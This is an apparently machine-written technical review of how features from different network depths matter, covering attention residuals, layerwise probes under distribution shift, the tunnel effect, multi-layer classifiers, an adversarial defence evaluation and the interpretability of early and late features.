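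Luo and colleagues report that their design outperformed attention residuals at every size they tested. At about 1 billion parameters, their model had a perplexity of 29.1, compared with 29.7 for an ordinary model and 31.8 for attention residuals. However, they tested their own version of attention residuals, which they describe as reading running totals, whereas the Kimi Team's formula uses individual outputs.

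One of their experiments suggests that this difference mattered. When they converted a trained ordinary model to attention residuals, its loss jumped from 2.8 to 3.96. If the embedding is x and two layers add a and b, the running totals are x, x + a and x + a + b, and their average is x + ⅔a + ⅓b. This average gives the newest output the least weight, so the trained layers receive unfamiliar input. The Kimi Team's formula averages the individual outputs x, a and b, which gives a third of the ordinary stream. Normalisation would remove that factor, so their formula should not have caused a jump.

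The models were also very early in training. Those with about 1 billion parameters had been trained on roughly 330 million tokens each, while even the smallest model in the Kimi Team's comparison of sizes was trained on 38.7 billion.

Another variant lets different parts of a layer's input come from different depths. The original design applies one set of weights to the whole vector. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (Luo, Cai and Hu, 2026) splits the vector into slices, or heads, each with its own weights, and gets the best results with four or eight heads. With 1 billion parameters and carefully filtered training data, the loss was 2.894 for an ordinary model, 2.759 with one head and 2.754 with eight. The difference between one head and eight is too small to distinguish from noise.

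They also split the query in trained one-head models into four slices and calculated the weights each slice alone would have given to the different depths. The average KL divergence between a slice's weights and the shared weights was 0.27 in a model with 100 million parameters and 0.70 in one with 1 billion, compared with 0.04 and 0.10 for random queries of the same size. This is the most direct measurement so far of a layer benefiting from several depths at once. But the slices are arbitrary sets of coordinates rather than identified features, and slices of one trained query may differ more in their weights than separately trained heads would.

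By contrast, the Kimi Team had found that splitting the weights among 16 heads raised the loss from 1.746 to 1.752, and concluded that a layer's output is relevant as a whole or not at all. The two results may be compatible, since Luo and colleagues also found that 16 heads were too many.

Qin and colleagues gave each layer four complete versions of every source instead of slicing it. Three of the versions mixed in information from neighbouring tokens, and each version had its own learned depth weights. In the 10-billion-parameter model, this lowered the loss from 1.867 with ordinary attention residuals to 1.847. When all four versions were identical, so that only the depth weights could differ, the loss was 1.862. A freer choice of depths therefore accounted for a quarter of the improvement, and the neighbouring tokens for the rest.

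### A failed replication

Many proposed improvements to transformers don't work outside the studies that introduced them. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, trained an ordinary model with 1.2 billion parameters and 19 modified versions, using the same data and settings for each. Only two modifications raised the average score on 12 benchmarks after correction for the number of comparisons. One of those two failed to train at 3 billion parameters.

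Models with attention residuals did much worse than ordinary models. At 1.2 billion parameters, their average score was 42.2%, compared with 48.3% for the ordinary model, and at 3 billion it was 43.2%, compared with 49.9%. Scores from three runs of the smaller ordinary model had a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, so chance can't explain a gap of 6 points. Attention residuals also made the loss 13% higher. None of the other three changes to residual connections helped either, although the study tested only a simplified form of hyper-connections.

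Zhao and colleagues checked their code against the published formula, but the code differs from it in two ways. It starts the queries at random values, although the Kimi Team says starting them at zero is essential for stable training. It also divides the scores by about 45, the square root of the vector's length. The random start probably did little harm, because this division shrinks the initial scores to around 0.02 and makes the weights almost equal. But the division also means that a query must be about 45 times as large to produce the same weights, so the weights might stay close to equal for longer.

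But a network with equal weights should perform like an ordinary one, not 13% worse. Something else probably went wrong, either in training or in what the layers read. Zhao and colleagues define each source as "the output of layer i", and the published description doesn't make clear whether that means what the layer added or the running total after it. If the layers read running totals, the newest outputs would get too little weight, as in the conversion experiment.

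Other researchers, including Qin and colleagues, have reproduced the gains. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on another language model, found that the block version lowered the loss by about 0.017 in models with 5 to 15 billion parameters and raised GSM8K scores by 4.9 points. In *Multi-Head Attention Residuals*, the one-head version helped at 1 billion parameters when the queries started at zero. It did worse than an ordinary model in a separate experiment with random starting queries and general web text, so either the starting queries or the data could explain the worse result.

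### Better access or easier training

Attention residuals could improve a network even if no layer needed early features. Because an ordinary residual stream grows with depth, later layers have to produce larger outputs to have as much influence as earlier ones. In the Kimi Team's 48-billion-parameter comparison, output size grew with depth in the ordinary model, and gradients were disproportionately large in the earliest layers. With attention residuals, output size rose and fell within each block instead of growing throughout, and gradients were more even across layers. Either change might make training easier.

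Several results favour this explanation. Hyper-connections give similar gains without letting layers select an earlier output. In the 32-layer model, using the same weights for every token gave more than half of the full gain, so much of the benefit didn't depend on choosing different depths for different inputs. DenseFormer also uses fixed weights over all earlier outputs but gained nothing, which suggests that how the outputs are weighted matters more than having access to them.

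Sandwich normalisation, one of the modifications in Zhao and colleagues' study, controls the scale of each layer's output by normalising it before adding it to an ordinary stream. It doesn't let layers choose which earlier layers to read. The average benchmark score rose by 0.5 points at 1.2 billion parameters and 1 point at 3 billion. The smaller gain wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the larger comes from a single run, so this is only weak evidence that controlling scale is enough on its own.

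The results from the model restricted to eight recent outputs, however, suggest that distant layers do matter. That model also replaced the growing stream with a weighted average, which should have kept the scale under control, but it did hardly better than the ordinary model. Still, better scale could have helped the model while lost information hurt it, and the two effects might have cancelled out. A stronger test would be to take a model trained with full access, set the weights on distant layers to zero for particular tokens, and see which predictions change.

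### Why an early layer may not hold low-level features

Even if late layers need early ones, the weights only show which depths a layer reads from, not which levels of abstraction it uses. Each weight applies to a layer's whole output, which can include features at several levels, as in AlexNet. In the block version of the 48-billion-parameter model, each weight applies to the combined output of six layers. A late layer that gives a block a weight of 0.3 could be using only the block's most abstract feature.

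Early layers in language models can also produce features close to the output. Chang and Bergen found that a GPT-2 model's stream already resembled a rough prediction of the next word after one layer. A late layer that reads the first layer might therefore be retrieving an early prediction rather than a detail of the input. Attention residuals could make this more common, because computing an abstract feature early is more useful when every later layer can read it directly.

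The embedding is the only source whose level of abstraction is fairly certain. It depends only on the current token, so it can't contain anything the model has computed from the context, although training may have given words with similar meanings similar embeddings. The Kimi Team and Luo and colleagues both found that late layers still give the embedding weight, but this doesn't show how those layers use it. For example, a late layer might read the current word to lower the score for repeating it. The word would then affect the output separately from the more abstract features, as the middle reading requires. But a layer could have exactly the same depth weight and make no use of the word.

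## Which levels generalise to new data

A late layer may use the embedding or an early feature only because it helped on the training data. Training strengthens any feature that predicts the training labels, including some that don't predict them on other data. For example, fur texture can help a network recognise dogs in the training data but fail for hairless dogs. Researchers call a systematic difference between training and test data a distribution shift.

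### Single layers under distribution shift

Trained networks usually choose a label from the features in their last layer. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, tested whether features from earlier layers generalise better when the test data differ from the training data. They froze the weights of trained image networks and trained a separate linear classifier on each layer's activations. The test data differed in one of four ways: a changed relation between image and label, different proportions of subgroups, added noise, or a different visual style.

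One of their test sets was CMNIST, a collection of coloured handwritten digits. The task is to separate 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Colour predicts the label better than the digit does in the training images, because some labels are deliberately wrong, but it has no relation to the label in the test images. When Uselis and Oh trained their classifiers on many shifted images, the best earlier layer of a residual network beat the last layer by 16.8 percentage points. On CIFAR photographs with added noise or blur, the best earlier layer led by 6.3 points with ten classes and 1.6 points with a hundred.

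Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, benefited much less. Their best earlier layer gained 1.1 points on CMNIST and 1.3 on the ten-class photographs, and lost 0.2 on the hundred-class ones. These gains are upper bounds, because Uselis and Oh chose the best layer using the test images.

In most of their other experiments, they chose the layer using a separate validation set of shifted images. This is common practice, but it requires some examples of the new conditions. The choice also doesn't transfer well between datasets. For the same type of noise, the best layer for CIFAR-10 was often not the best for CIFAR-100. Someone without any shifted images could still use the second-to-last layer, which usually did better than the last.

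Earlier layers in a residual image network also output more numbers, so a linear classifier has more inputs to use. Uselis and Oh tested how much this matters on noisy CIFAR-10 images by compressing every layer's output to 512 numbers. Layer 6 of 8, the best layer, originally had 4,096 numbers and led the last layer by 5.4 points. After compression it still led by 4.7. Layer 5 originally had 8,192 numbers, and its lead fell from 4.4 points to 1.5. Size therefore explains most of layer 5's lead but little of layer 6's.

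### Middle layers of language models

Skean, Arefin and colleagues made a similar comparison for text in *Layer by Layer* (2025). They used the activations of each layer as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a whole text, and tested the embeddings on 32 tasks such as sorting texts by topic. In nearly every task, some middle layer did better than the last one. The average gain was between 2 and 16 percentage points.

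The average over all 32 tasks tended to peak around the middle of the network. Luck doesn't explain this, although with dozens of layers to choose from, one will often beat the last by luck on a single task. A likelier reason is that the last layers of a language model prepare the next word and lose other information about the input, as Clancy's account of the output side of a network predicts.

Skean and colleagues found a different pattern in four vision transformers, whose accuracy at classifying photographs rose all the way to the last layer. In a fifth, AIM, accuracy peaked in the middle layers. AIM was trained to predict the next patch of an image from the previous ones, much as a language model predicts the next word, and Skean and colleagues conclude that this sequential training causes the peak. That can't be the whole explanation, because BERT also did better in its middle layers,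 and it was trained to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides.

They also measured how widely the tokens of one prompt spread out in each layer. If p₁, p₂, … are the shares of the total variation along different directions, the measure is the entropy

S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Four directions with equal shares give an entropy S of 1.39, while shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.17. The entropy dipped sharply in Pythia's middle layers, so the tokens there varied mainly along a few directions, but it stayed high throughout BERT. The middle layers of both models made better embeddings than the last layer, so good embeddings don't seem to require compression within a prompt.

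### How late layers lose information

An image classifier has to give every dog the same label, however much the photographs differ. Its last layer can do this by mapping all the dogs to nearly the same point. Papyan, Han and Donoho described this effect in 2020 and called it neural collapse. One way to measure it for two classes i and j is

V = (Varᵢ + Varⱼ) / (2‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖²)

where Var is how much the examples of a class vary around their centre μ. If two classes each have a variance of 4 and their centres are 2 apart, V is 1. If the variances shrink to 0.04 and the centres move to a distance of 4, V falls to 0.0025. The two classes are then very easy to separate, but almost nothing remains to distinguish one dog from another. Uselis and Oh found that an 18-layer residual network had its lowest V in the last layer, even on noisy images unlike those it had trained on.

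Complete collapse would refute the middle reading for that network, because its last layer would contain only information about the class. Real networks don't collapse completely, especially on new images, so some lower-level information can remain in that layer.

In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) found that this compression can extend over much of a network. They trained several types of image network and attached a linear classifier to each layer. In a 19-layer VGG trained on CIFAR-10, the classifier on layer 7 reached at least 98% of the final accuracy. The later layers, which they call the tunnel, mostly compressed the representation until it varied in about as many directions as there were classes.

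To test the features on new data, Masarczyk and colleagues trained further classifiers on ten classes from CIFAR-100 without changing the network. Accuracy was usually highest just before the tunnel and fell inside it. In simple fully connected networks, adding layers made the tunnel longer but left the feature-building part unchanged. Training on fewer classes also lengthened the tunnel. The tunnel's layers therefore built more invariant features, in Buckner's sense, but lost information that another task would need.

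The network still depends on its tunnel. When Masarczyk and colleagues reset the tunnel's weights to their values before training, performance fell sharply. Layer 7 already contained the information needed to separate the classes, but the output step had adapted to the compressed form the tunnel produces.

### When the tunnel disappears

Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, suspected that small images and few classes had exaggerated the tunnel effect. They trained 64 networks under different conditions and tested each on eight other datasets, using 8,604 linear classifiers in total. For each network and dataset, they calculated

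r = 100 × a_p / a_m

where a_m is the accuracy of the best layer and a_p the accuracy of the last one. If the best layer scores 60% and the last scores 45%, the network retains 75% of its performance. By this measure, 39 of the 64 networks had strong tunnels, retaining less than 80% on average, and four had practically none.

Several changes to the training or the design shortened or weakened the tunnel:

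| Change | Performance retained before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly crop and flip the training images | 64% | 78% |
| Use 11 layers instead of 17 | 69% | 89% |
| Don't shrink the image in the first two stages | 65% | 84% |

Larger images also helped, but only slightly on this measure. The number of classes mattered more than the number of images. When all the networks trained on 10,000 images, those that learned 100 classes had much weaker tunnels than those that learned 10. Harun and colleagues also examined eight widely used networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Two versions of a 50-layer residual network had weak tunnels, and most of the others had none.

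A network that has to distinguish a hundred classes can't discard as much information as one that has to distinguish two, which may explain part of the pattern in Uselis and Oh's results. In their residual networks, the gain from using an earlier layer fell from 16.8 points with two classes to 6.3 with ten and 1.6 with a hundred. The datasets differ in many other ways, so the number of classes is only one possible cause.

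Harun and colleagues disagree with Masarczyk and colleagues about whether tunnel layers learn anything specific to the task. Masarczyk and colleagues swapped tunnels between two networks, each trained on one half of CIFAR-10, without losing accuracy. When Harun and colleagues did the same with two halves of a 100-class dataset, accuracy on the first half fell from 64% to 38% with small images and from 74% to 54% with large ones. The later layers in these networks were therefore doing more than compressing finished features.

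### When more abstract features help

Learning many tasks can make a representation more abstract without the loss of information that collapse causes. Johnston and Fusi showed this with artificial data described by five independent variables, comparable to a berry's colour and shape. They first scrambled the variables into a non-abstract code, in which each neuron responded only to particular combinations. They then trained a second network to perform yes-or-no tasks from this code, each defined by a random flat boundary through the five-variable space.

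The second network's representation collapsed to roughly one dimension with a single task, and a flat two-dimensional structure began to appear with two. With at least as many tasks as variables, the network recovered all five variables in a form that met the geometric definition of abstraction. These representations also let it learn new tasks from few examples.

The number of tasks matters because each task depends on a single weighted combination of the variables. Three tasks require at most three combinations, so the network can discard the rest, whereas five random tasks normally require all five. This fits Harun and colleagues' result for the number of classes, although labelling an image with one of 100 classes isn't quite the same as doing 100 separate tasks.

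Whether more abstraction helps on new data therefore depends partly on how abstraction is defined. A collapsed layer discards almost every difference within a class, which makes it highly abstract in the sense of invariance, but it transfers badly. Johnston and Fusi's multi-task network is abstract in the geometric sense and transfers well, while keeping every variable. However, its new tasks used the same five variables as its training tasks. Its abstraction would probably not help with a task that depended on a sixth variable that no training task required.

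In *Abstraction Mechanisms Predict Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Gain and Siegelmann (2019) looked for a more general link between abstraction and test accuracy. They drew on a brain-imaging result that more abstract tasks produce relatively more activity in regions far from the senses. They calculated the complexity of each image x, α(x), as the entropy of its pixel values. For each image, they then summed the activations in each layer and fitted a straight line to the totals. The slope, β(x), is positive if activity increases with depth. Their measure is the correlation between α and β over the images in a dataset.

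The measure correlated strongly with test accuracy across 147 trained networks. These networks cover six datasets and four designs, which make only 24 combinations, so many of the 147 are the same network at different stages of training. The datasets also range from handwritten digits to ImageNet, so part of the correlation could reflect how hard each dataset is.

More basically, pixel entropy is a poor measure of abstraction. Shuffling the pixels of a dog photograph makes the dog unrecognisable but leaves the entropy unchanged, and random noise can have a higher entropy than any photograph. The result links accuracy to where in the network complex images produce activity, but it doesn't show that the more accurate networks had more abstract features.

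### Texture, colour and shape

Neural networks can learn to rely on simple features even when more abstract ones would generalise better. Geirhos and colleagues argued that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture. They tested networks on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Texture is a reliable cue in ordinary photographs, because cats nearly always have cat fur, but it fails when texture and shape conflict.

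CMNIST creates the same conflict between colour and shape. Suppose the label agrees with the digit in 75% of the training images and with the colour in 90%. A network that uses only colour then scores 90% in training, and one that uses only the digit scores 75%. If colour is unrelated to the label in new data, the first network drops to 50%, while the second stays at 75%. Minimising training error favours colour, although the digit's shape is more abstract and more reliable.

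On CMNIST, an earlier layer did 16.8 points better than the last, but the task depended on the digit's shape, which is a higher-level feature than colour. Training had adapted the last layer to colour, the simpler cue, while the earlier layer had kept more information about shape. The earlier layer's advantage is therefore not evidence that lower-level features generalise better.

Uselis and Oh also tested their classifiers on images with conflicting cues and on plain silhouettes, which have no texture. They had trained the classifiers only on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The best earlier layer beat the last by about 2 points on these test images, compared with 0.9 and 0.3 points on two sets of unusual photographs and drawings. Uselis and Oh suggest that the gain was larger where the network had to rely on shape. But they chose the layers using the test images, which could partly explain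 differences this small.

### Is the last layer enough after all?

A network can fail when the data distribution shifts, even if its last hidden layer contains the right features, because its final classifier gives them too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson argued this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2023). Their method keeps the features fixed and retrains only the final linear classifier, using data in which the misleading cue from training no longer predicts the label.

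Uselis and Oh compared this method with their own on three datasets. Waterbirds tests whether a classifier can tell waterbirds from land birds, and most waterbirds in the training images appear against water. CelebA tests whether it can recognise blond hair, and few blond people in the dataset are men. MultiCelebA has several misleading cues at once. The scores below are accuracies on the group the classifier most often gets wrong, such as blond men.

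| Classifier | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiCelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer, original training data | 79.4% | 56.0% | 20.8% |
| Best earlier layer, original training data | 87.1% | 82.0% | 46.0% |
| Last layer, balanced data | 92.9% | 88.6% | 76.4% |
| Best earlier layer, balanced data | 93.0% | 89.7% | 79.6% |

On CelebA, balancing the data raises the last layer's score by 32.6 points. Balancing doesn't change the features, so the last layer already contained most of the information about hair colour in blond men. With balanced data, moving to an earlier layer adds only 1.1 points on CelebA and 0.1 on Waterbirds. These results support Kirichenko and colleagues.

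With the original training data, however, the earlier layers do far better. A classifier on the last layer seems to pick up the misleading cue more readily, perhaps because training has already made that cue prominent there. Uselis and Oh found some evidence for a related explanation. For each group, they compared the average squared distance between training and test images with the average distance among the training images alone:

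sensitivity = |1 − d(train, test) / d(train, train)|

If the distances are 12 and 10, the sensitivity is 0.2. For the rare groups in CelebA and MultiCelebA, sensitivity was much higher in the last layer than in the middle ones. In the last layer, new photographs of blond men were therefore further from those in the training data, and a classifier fitted to the training data was less likely to classify them correctly.

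The last layer works less well when there are several misleading cues or few balanced examples. On MultiCelebA, the earlier layer still leads by 3.2 points with all the balanced data, and the lead grows to 27 points with 3% of that data or less. The last layer's weakness is clearer on CMNIST, where it trailed even with plenty of shifted images. A more flexible classifier doesn't seem to recover the information missing from the last layer. On noisy CIFAR-10 images, adding a hidden layer of 512 neurons to the classifier raised the last layer's accuracy from 70.3% to only 71.0%, while a linear classifier two layers earlier reached 75.7%.

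### Combining features from several layers

All the comparisons so far use one layer at a time, so they can't show whether a combination would do better. Evci, Dumoulin and colleagues (2022), in *Head2Toe*, tested combinations on 19 new image tasks with 1,000 training examples each. They took networks trained on ImageNet, kept their weights fixed, and collected features from all the layers. A first round of training gave each feature i a score

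sᵢ = √(Σⱼ wᵢⱼ²)

where wᵢⱼ is the weight from that feature to class j. A feature with weights of 3 and 4 scores 5, and one with weights of 0.3 and 0.4 scores 0.5. The method then keeps only the highest-scoring features and trains a new linear classifier on them.

For a 50-layer residual network, average accuracy rose from 57.0% with the last layer alone to 65.8%. For a vision transformer, it rose from 52.8% to 63.3%. Retraining the whole network gave similar average accuracy, at 63.6% and 63.2% respectively.

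The gains from adding other layers depended on how far the new task was from ImageNet. Evci and colleagues measured this distance by comparing the accuracy of the last-layer classifier with that of a network trained from scratch. On recognising breeds of cats and dogs, the last-layer classifier was 74 points more accurate, and adding other layers raised its accuracy only from 87.4% to 87.6%. On reading house numbers, it was 12 points less accurate, and adding other layers raised its accuracy from 47.5% to 84.1%.

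This supports a limited form of the strong reading. On tasks like those in training, the last layer contains nearly everything useful, but on very different tasks a classifier does much worse without the other layers. Evci and colleagues added the classifier that combines layers after training, for tasks the network hadn't learned. Their result therefore shows which features are available in a trained network, not how the network produces its original labels.

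Vessio (2025), in *LAYA*, built the combination into the output step itself. LAYA converts every layer's activations to a common size and adds them up with weights that depend on the image:

h = α₁(x)g₁(h₁) + α₂(x)g₂(h₂) + … + α_L(x)g_L(h_L)

Here gᵢ is the conversion for layer i, and the weights αᵢ(x) add up to 1. Vessio compared LAYA with three alternatives: using only the last layer, using the same weights for every image, and placing all the layers' features side by side.

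| Output step | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Photographs (CIFAR-10) | Styles of art |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 88.3% | 71.1% | 66.5% |
| Fixed weights | 88.1% | 71.4% | 80.8% |
| Features side by side | 87.9% | 71.6% | 81.7% |
| LAYA | 88.3% | 72.1% | 79.7% |

Combining layers made little difference on clothing and photographs, where the network and its output step were trained together. On CIFAR-10, LAYA put almost all its weight on the last stage. For paintings, Vessio used a frozen vision transformer trained on ordinary images, and every method of combining layers beat the last layer alone by more than 13 points. This matches the pattern in *Head2Toe*, where combining layers matters most when the features come from a different task.

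LAYA's weights for the paintings were concentrated on blocks 7, 9, 11 and 12 of the network's 12. The classifier therefore drew on several depths but made little use of the first half of the network. It relied mostly on block 7 for Cubism and on block 9 for Impressionism. Vessio suggests that middle blocks may hold information about brushwork and colour, but didn't test which features they contain.

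### Several layers or the best single one?

Vessio did not test an earlier block alone. If block 9 alone could reach 80% on the paintings, the advantage would come from avoiding the last layer rather than combining levels. The combined output steps also have extra trainable weights, which could explain part of their advantage. A fair test would compare several layers with the best single layer, giving the classifier the same number of features in both cases.

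*Head2Toe* contains two comparisons that come close. In one, Evci and colleagues added about 2,048 features from one other layer to the 2,048 in the last layer, which improved accuracy by 3.5% on average. As a control, they instead added the last layer of a second network with different starting weights, so the classifier had the same number of features, all from last layers. The control did about 1% worse than adding the other layer. However, they used the test results to choose the other layer separately for each task, and the control involved no such choice. This difference could explain a gap of that size.

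The other comparison was between selecting individual features from anywhere in the network and selecting whole layers, with the same total number of features. Selecting individual features did better on average, and about 1,000 features worked best. Each layer supplied about 2,048 features, so at that total the whole-layer method used roughly one layer. This result favours combining layers, but the whole-layer method ranked layers by their features' average score. A layer with a few excellent features and many useless ones would rank low, so the chosen layer may not have been the best one.

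The clearest result comes from *Masked Scene Modeling* (2025), which used a frozen network to label the objects in three-dimensional scenes. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions, averaged over the types of object. The best single layer scored 62.8, and all the layers together scored 68.7, whether they were placed side by side or added. The sum contains no more numbers than one of the vectors added, so a larger number of features doesn't explain its gain of almost 6 points. Leaving out the first layer lowered the score to 67.1, and leaving out the fifth lowered it to 64.4.

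Labelling a scene requires identifying each object and locating its exact boundaries, so an abstract feature alone would probably not be enough, as in U-Net's task of outlining cells. The result may not extend to tasks with a single label. Even where several layers help, a few may be enough. In *Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them* (2025), which combines image models for new tasks, six layers spread through the network averaged 73.5%, and all the layers together averaged 73.8%.

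### A defence built on several layers

Combining layers might also protect a network against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a wrong answer. If each level of abstraction had different weaknesses, a change that caused errors in one layer would not cause them in the others. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, used this idea. Their defence gives the network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions, trains a classifier on each of several layers, and combines the results.

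The combining rule, CrossMax, limits the influence of any one layer. Suppose three layers give the labels cat, dog and frog these scores, and an attacker has manipulated the third layer:

| Layer | Cat | Dog | Frog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 20 |

Frog has the highest average score, at 7. CrossMax first subtracts the highest score in each layer's row from that row, then does the same for each column. The frog column becomes −4, −4 and 0, and the cat column becomes 0, 0 and −19. If the rule takes the second-highest value in each column, cat scores 0, dog −1 and frog −4, so the answer is cat. The attacker would have to manipulate at least two layers.

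The defence seemed to work. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues ran the published code against a standard set of attacks in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), and it still labelled 62% of CIFAR-10 images and 48% of CIFAR-100 images correctly. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, which is hard to see.

Stronger attacks by Zhang and colleagues reduced these figures to 11% and 14%. Such attacks use the gradient to find small changes to the pixels that will alter the network's answer. The defence's random noise and combining rule made the gradient too erratic to follow, so the standard attacks missed harmful changes. Zhang and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random runs. They also prepared altered images on a simpler version of the network that averaged the layers' scores, and used them against the full defence.

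Fort (2025) showed in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the attacks in the first version of this evaluation changed pixels by up to 20 times the permitted amount. The 11% and 14% figures come from the corrected version, which respects the limit. Fort argues that the defence keeps some robustness against attacks within the limit, which is compatible with those figures but much weaker than the original claim.

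The evaluation tested the whole defence, so it doesn't separate the effect of using several layers from the effects of the noise and the multiple resolutions. It does show that the layers' weaknesses overlapped too much for CrossMax to protect against many of the manipulated images. On CIFAR-10, switching to images prepared on the averaging version lowered accuracy from 54% to 33%. CrossMax should ignore a single manipulated layer, so many of those images must have misled several layer classifiers at once.

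## Which levels people can interpret

Explaining a network's output requires choosing which features to describe. A feature that transfers well to new data may still be hard for a person to recognise. This difficulty varies between layers and between models, and people easily confuse the two kinds of variation.

### Strong models and deep layers

Chris Olah, one of the researchers who found InceptionV1's curve detectors, conjectures that as models get stronger, they become harder to interpret, then easier, then harder again. Hubinger (2019) described this view in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* after long discussions with Olah, but warned that the account is an interpretation. The simplest models, such as linear regression, are easy to read because each coefficient gives the weight of one input. Olah's theory is that somewhat stronger models are harder to read because they lack the capacity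 to represent the concepts they need, so they rely on confused substitutes. Still stronger models have room for the proper concepts and are easier to interpret, as InceptionV1 is compared with AlexNet. He expects interpretability to keep rising until roughly human-level performance, after which the concepts remain crisp but become alien to people.

The conjecture compares whole models, so it doesn't predict how early and late layers differ within one model. Its reasoning doesn't apply to layers either. The final fall in Olah's curve comes from concepts that people lack, and a concept can be far removed from the pixels without being one of these. For example, "dog" is among the most abstract features in an image classifier, and people understand it easily.

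Evidence for the rise is mixed. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested how well people understood 767 units from nine image networks. Participants saw some images that activated a unit strongly and some that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it strongly, so guessing would be right half the time. Across more than 130,000 responses, none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the most recent designs seemed harder. Neither larger models nor larger training sets made units easier to interpret.

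This test can't always distinguish between explanations at different levels of abstraction. A participant who thinks a unit detects cats and another who thinks it detects pointed shapes will both choose a cat's face over a snail's shell, so both can score well.

Cammarata's results in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) conflict with Olah's explanation of the early dip. Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable at every size. The smaller networks used one neuron for many kinds of car, for example, while the larger ones had neurons for particular cars. Limited capacity made concepts in these networks more general rather than more confused. However, networks that label everyday objects are a poor test of the predicted final fall, because people already have the concepts those networks need.

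### Early, middle and late layers

Ameisen and colleagues found input and output features the easiest to label in their attribution graphs. Input features, common in early layers, activate on particular words or groups of closely related words. Output features, common in late layers, raise the scores of particular words. Features in the middle layers were more abstract and took more work to label. The researchers might need to examine the texts that activate such a feature, the words it promotes and the other features it connects to.

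Clancy's division between recognising the input and driving the output suggests why middle features might be harder to interpret. An early feature is only a step or two from the prompt and a late one is only a step or two from the answer, but a middle feature may be many steps from both.

Even a feature that is easy to interpret can need different labels for different purposes. Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". Three of the active features respond to the word "digital" in different forms and contexts. The researchers grouped the three because only the word's first letter matters for this answer, but that grouping would be useless for explaining a prediction about electronics.

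An earlier automated study, *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), found a different pattern, in which explanations tended to score lower for neurons in later layers. GPT-4 read passages marked with the activations of a GPT-2 XL neuron, wrote a short explanation, and then used it to predict the neuron's activations. The score was the correlation between predicted and real values. Only about 1.7% of the model's neurons counted as interpretable, even by the most generous measure.

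Ameisen and colleagues found late features among the easiest to label, while Bills and colleagues found late neurons the hardest to explain. These findings differ partly because Bills and colleagues explained neurons by the text that activates them, which works better near a network's input than near its output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from layer 28 of the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B. One neuron there adds "John" to the prediction in prompts about two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the text that activates this neuron didn't mention John.

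Cammarata describes a similar mistake with a neuron for the *Titanic*. A tool had listed several apparently unrelated uses, but the neuron often detected that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it analyzed only the preceding text.

*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the human participants with an automated measure and applied it to more than 70 million units from 835 image models. A unit's interpretability depended on both the position and the width of its layer. If late layers are wider than early ones, a difference in interpretability between them may therefore be due largely to width rather than abstraction. More accurate models also tended to have less interpretable units, which is further evidence that interpretability does not simply rise with model strength.

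### How a feature dictionary sets the level

Many researchers gave up on interpreting individual neurons and turned to sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder learns a set of directions, called a dictionary, and the dictionary's size affects how abstract its features are. A small dictionary may have one feature for mathematics, while a larger one may have separate features for algebra and geometry and none for mathematics in general. Researchers call this feature splitting. Someone who saw only the larger dictionary could conclude that the network has no general concept of mathematics, even though both dictionaries come from the same network.

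*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a less obvious problem with dictionary entries that track a word's first letter. Some of these entries seemed to have a clear meaning but failed to activate on particular words that fitted it, because an entry for the specific word activated instead.

The cause is the way the dictionary is trained. A common method minimises

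‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ aᵢ

where x is the layer's activations, x̂ is the dictionary's reconstruction of them, aᵢ is the activation of entry i, and λ sets the penalty for using entries. Suppose the network represents "apple" as the sum of two directions at right angles, each of length 1. One means "starts with A", and the other contains everything specific to apples. A dictionary with an entry for each direction reconstructs the word perfectly, with two activations of 1 and a penalty of 2λ.

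A second dictionary could have an "apple" entry that points along the sum of the two directions. It also reconstructs the word perfectly, but with a single activation of √2, so the penalty is only 1.41λ. Training therefore favors the second dictionary, in which "apple" has absorbed part of "starts with A". The "starts with A" entry still activates on "ant" and "arrow" but not on "apple". If 30 of the 100 A-words in a text have their own entries, "starts with A" might activate on only the other 70. Every activation would fit the label, so a researcher who checked only those would find nothing wrong.

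Absorption can make a serial route look like a bypass. Suppose the network uses the general "starts with A" direction to build an acronym. A graph based on the second dictionary would show an arrow directly from "apple" to the answer and omit "starts with A". The direct arrow from "Dallas" to "Austin" could arise similarly if the "Dallas" feature had absorbed part of "Texas". Evidence for the middle reading, on which lower-level features bypass higher-level ones, is therefore weaker when it comes only from arrows between dictionary features.

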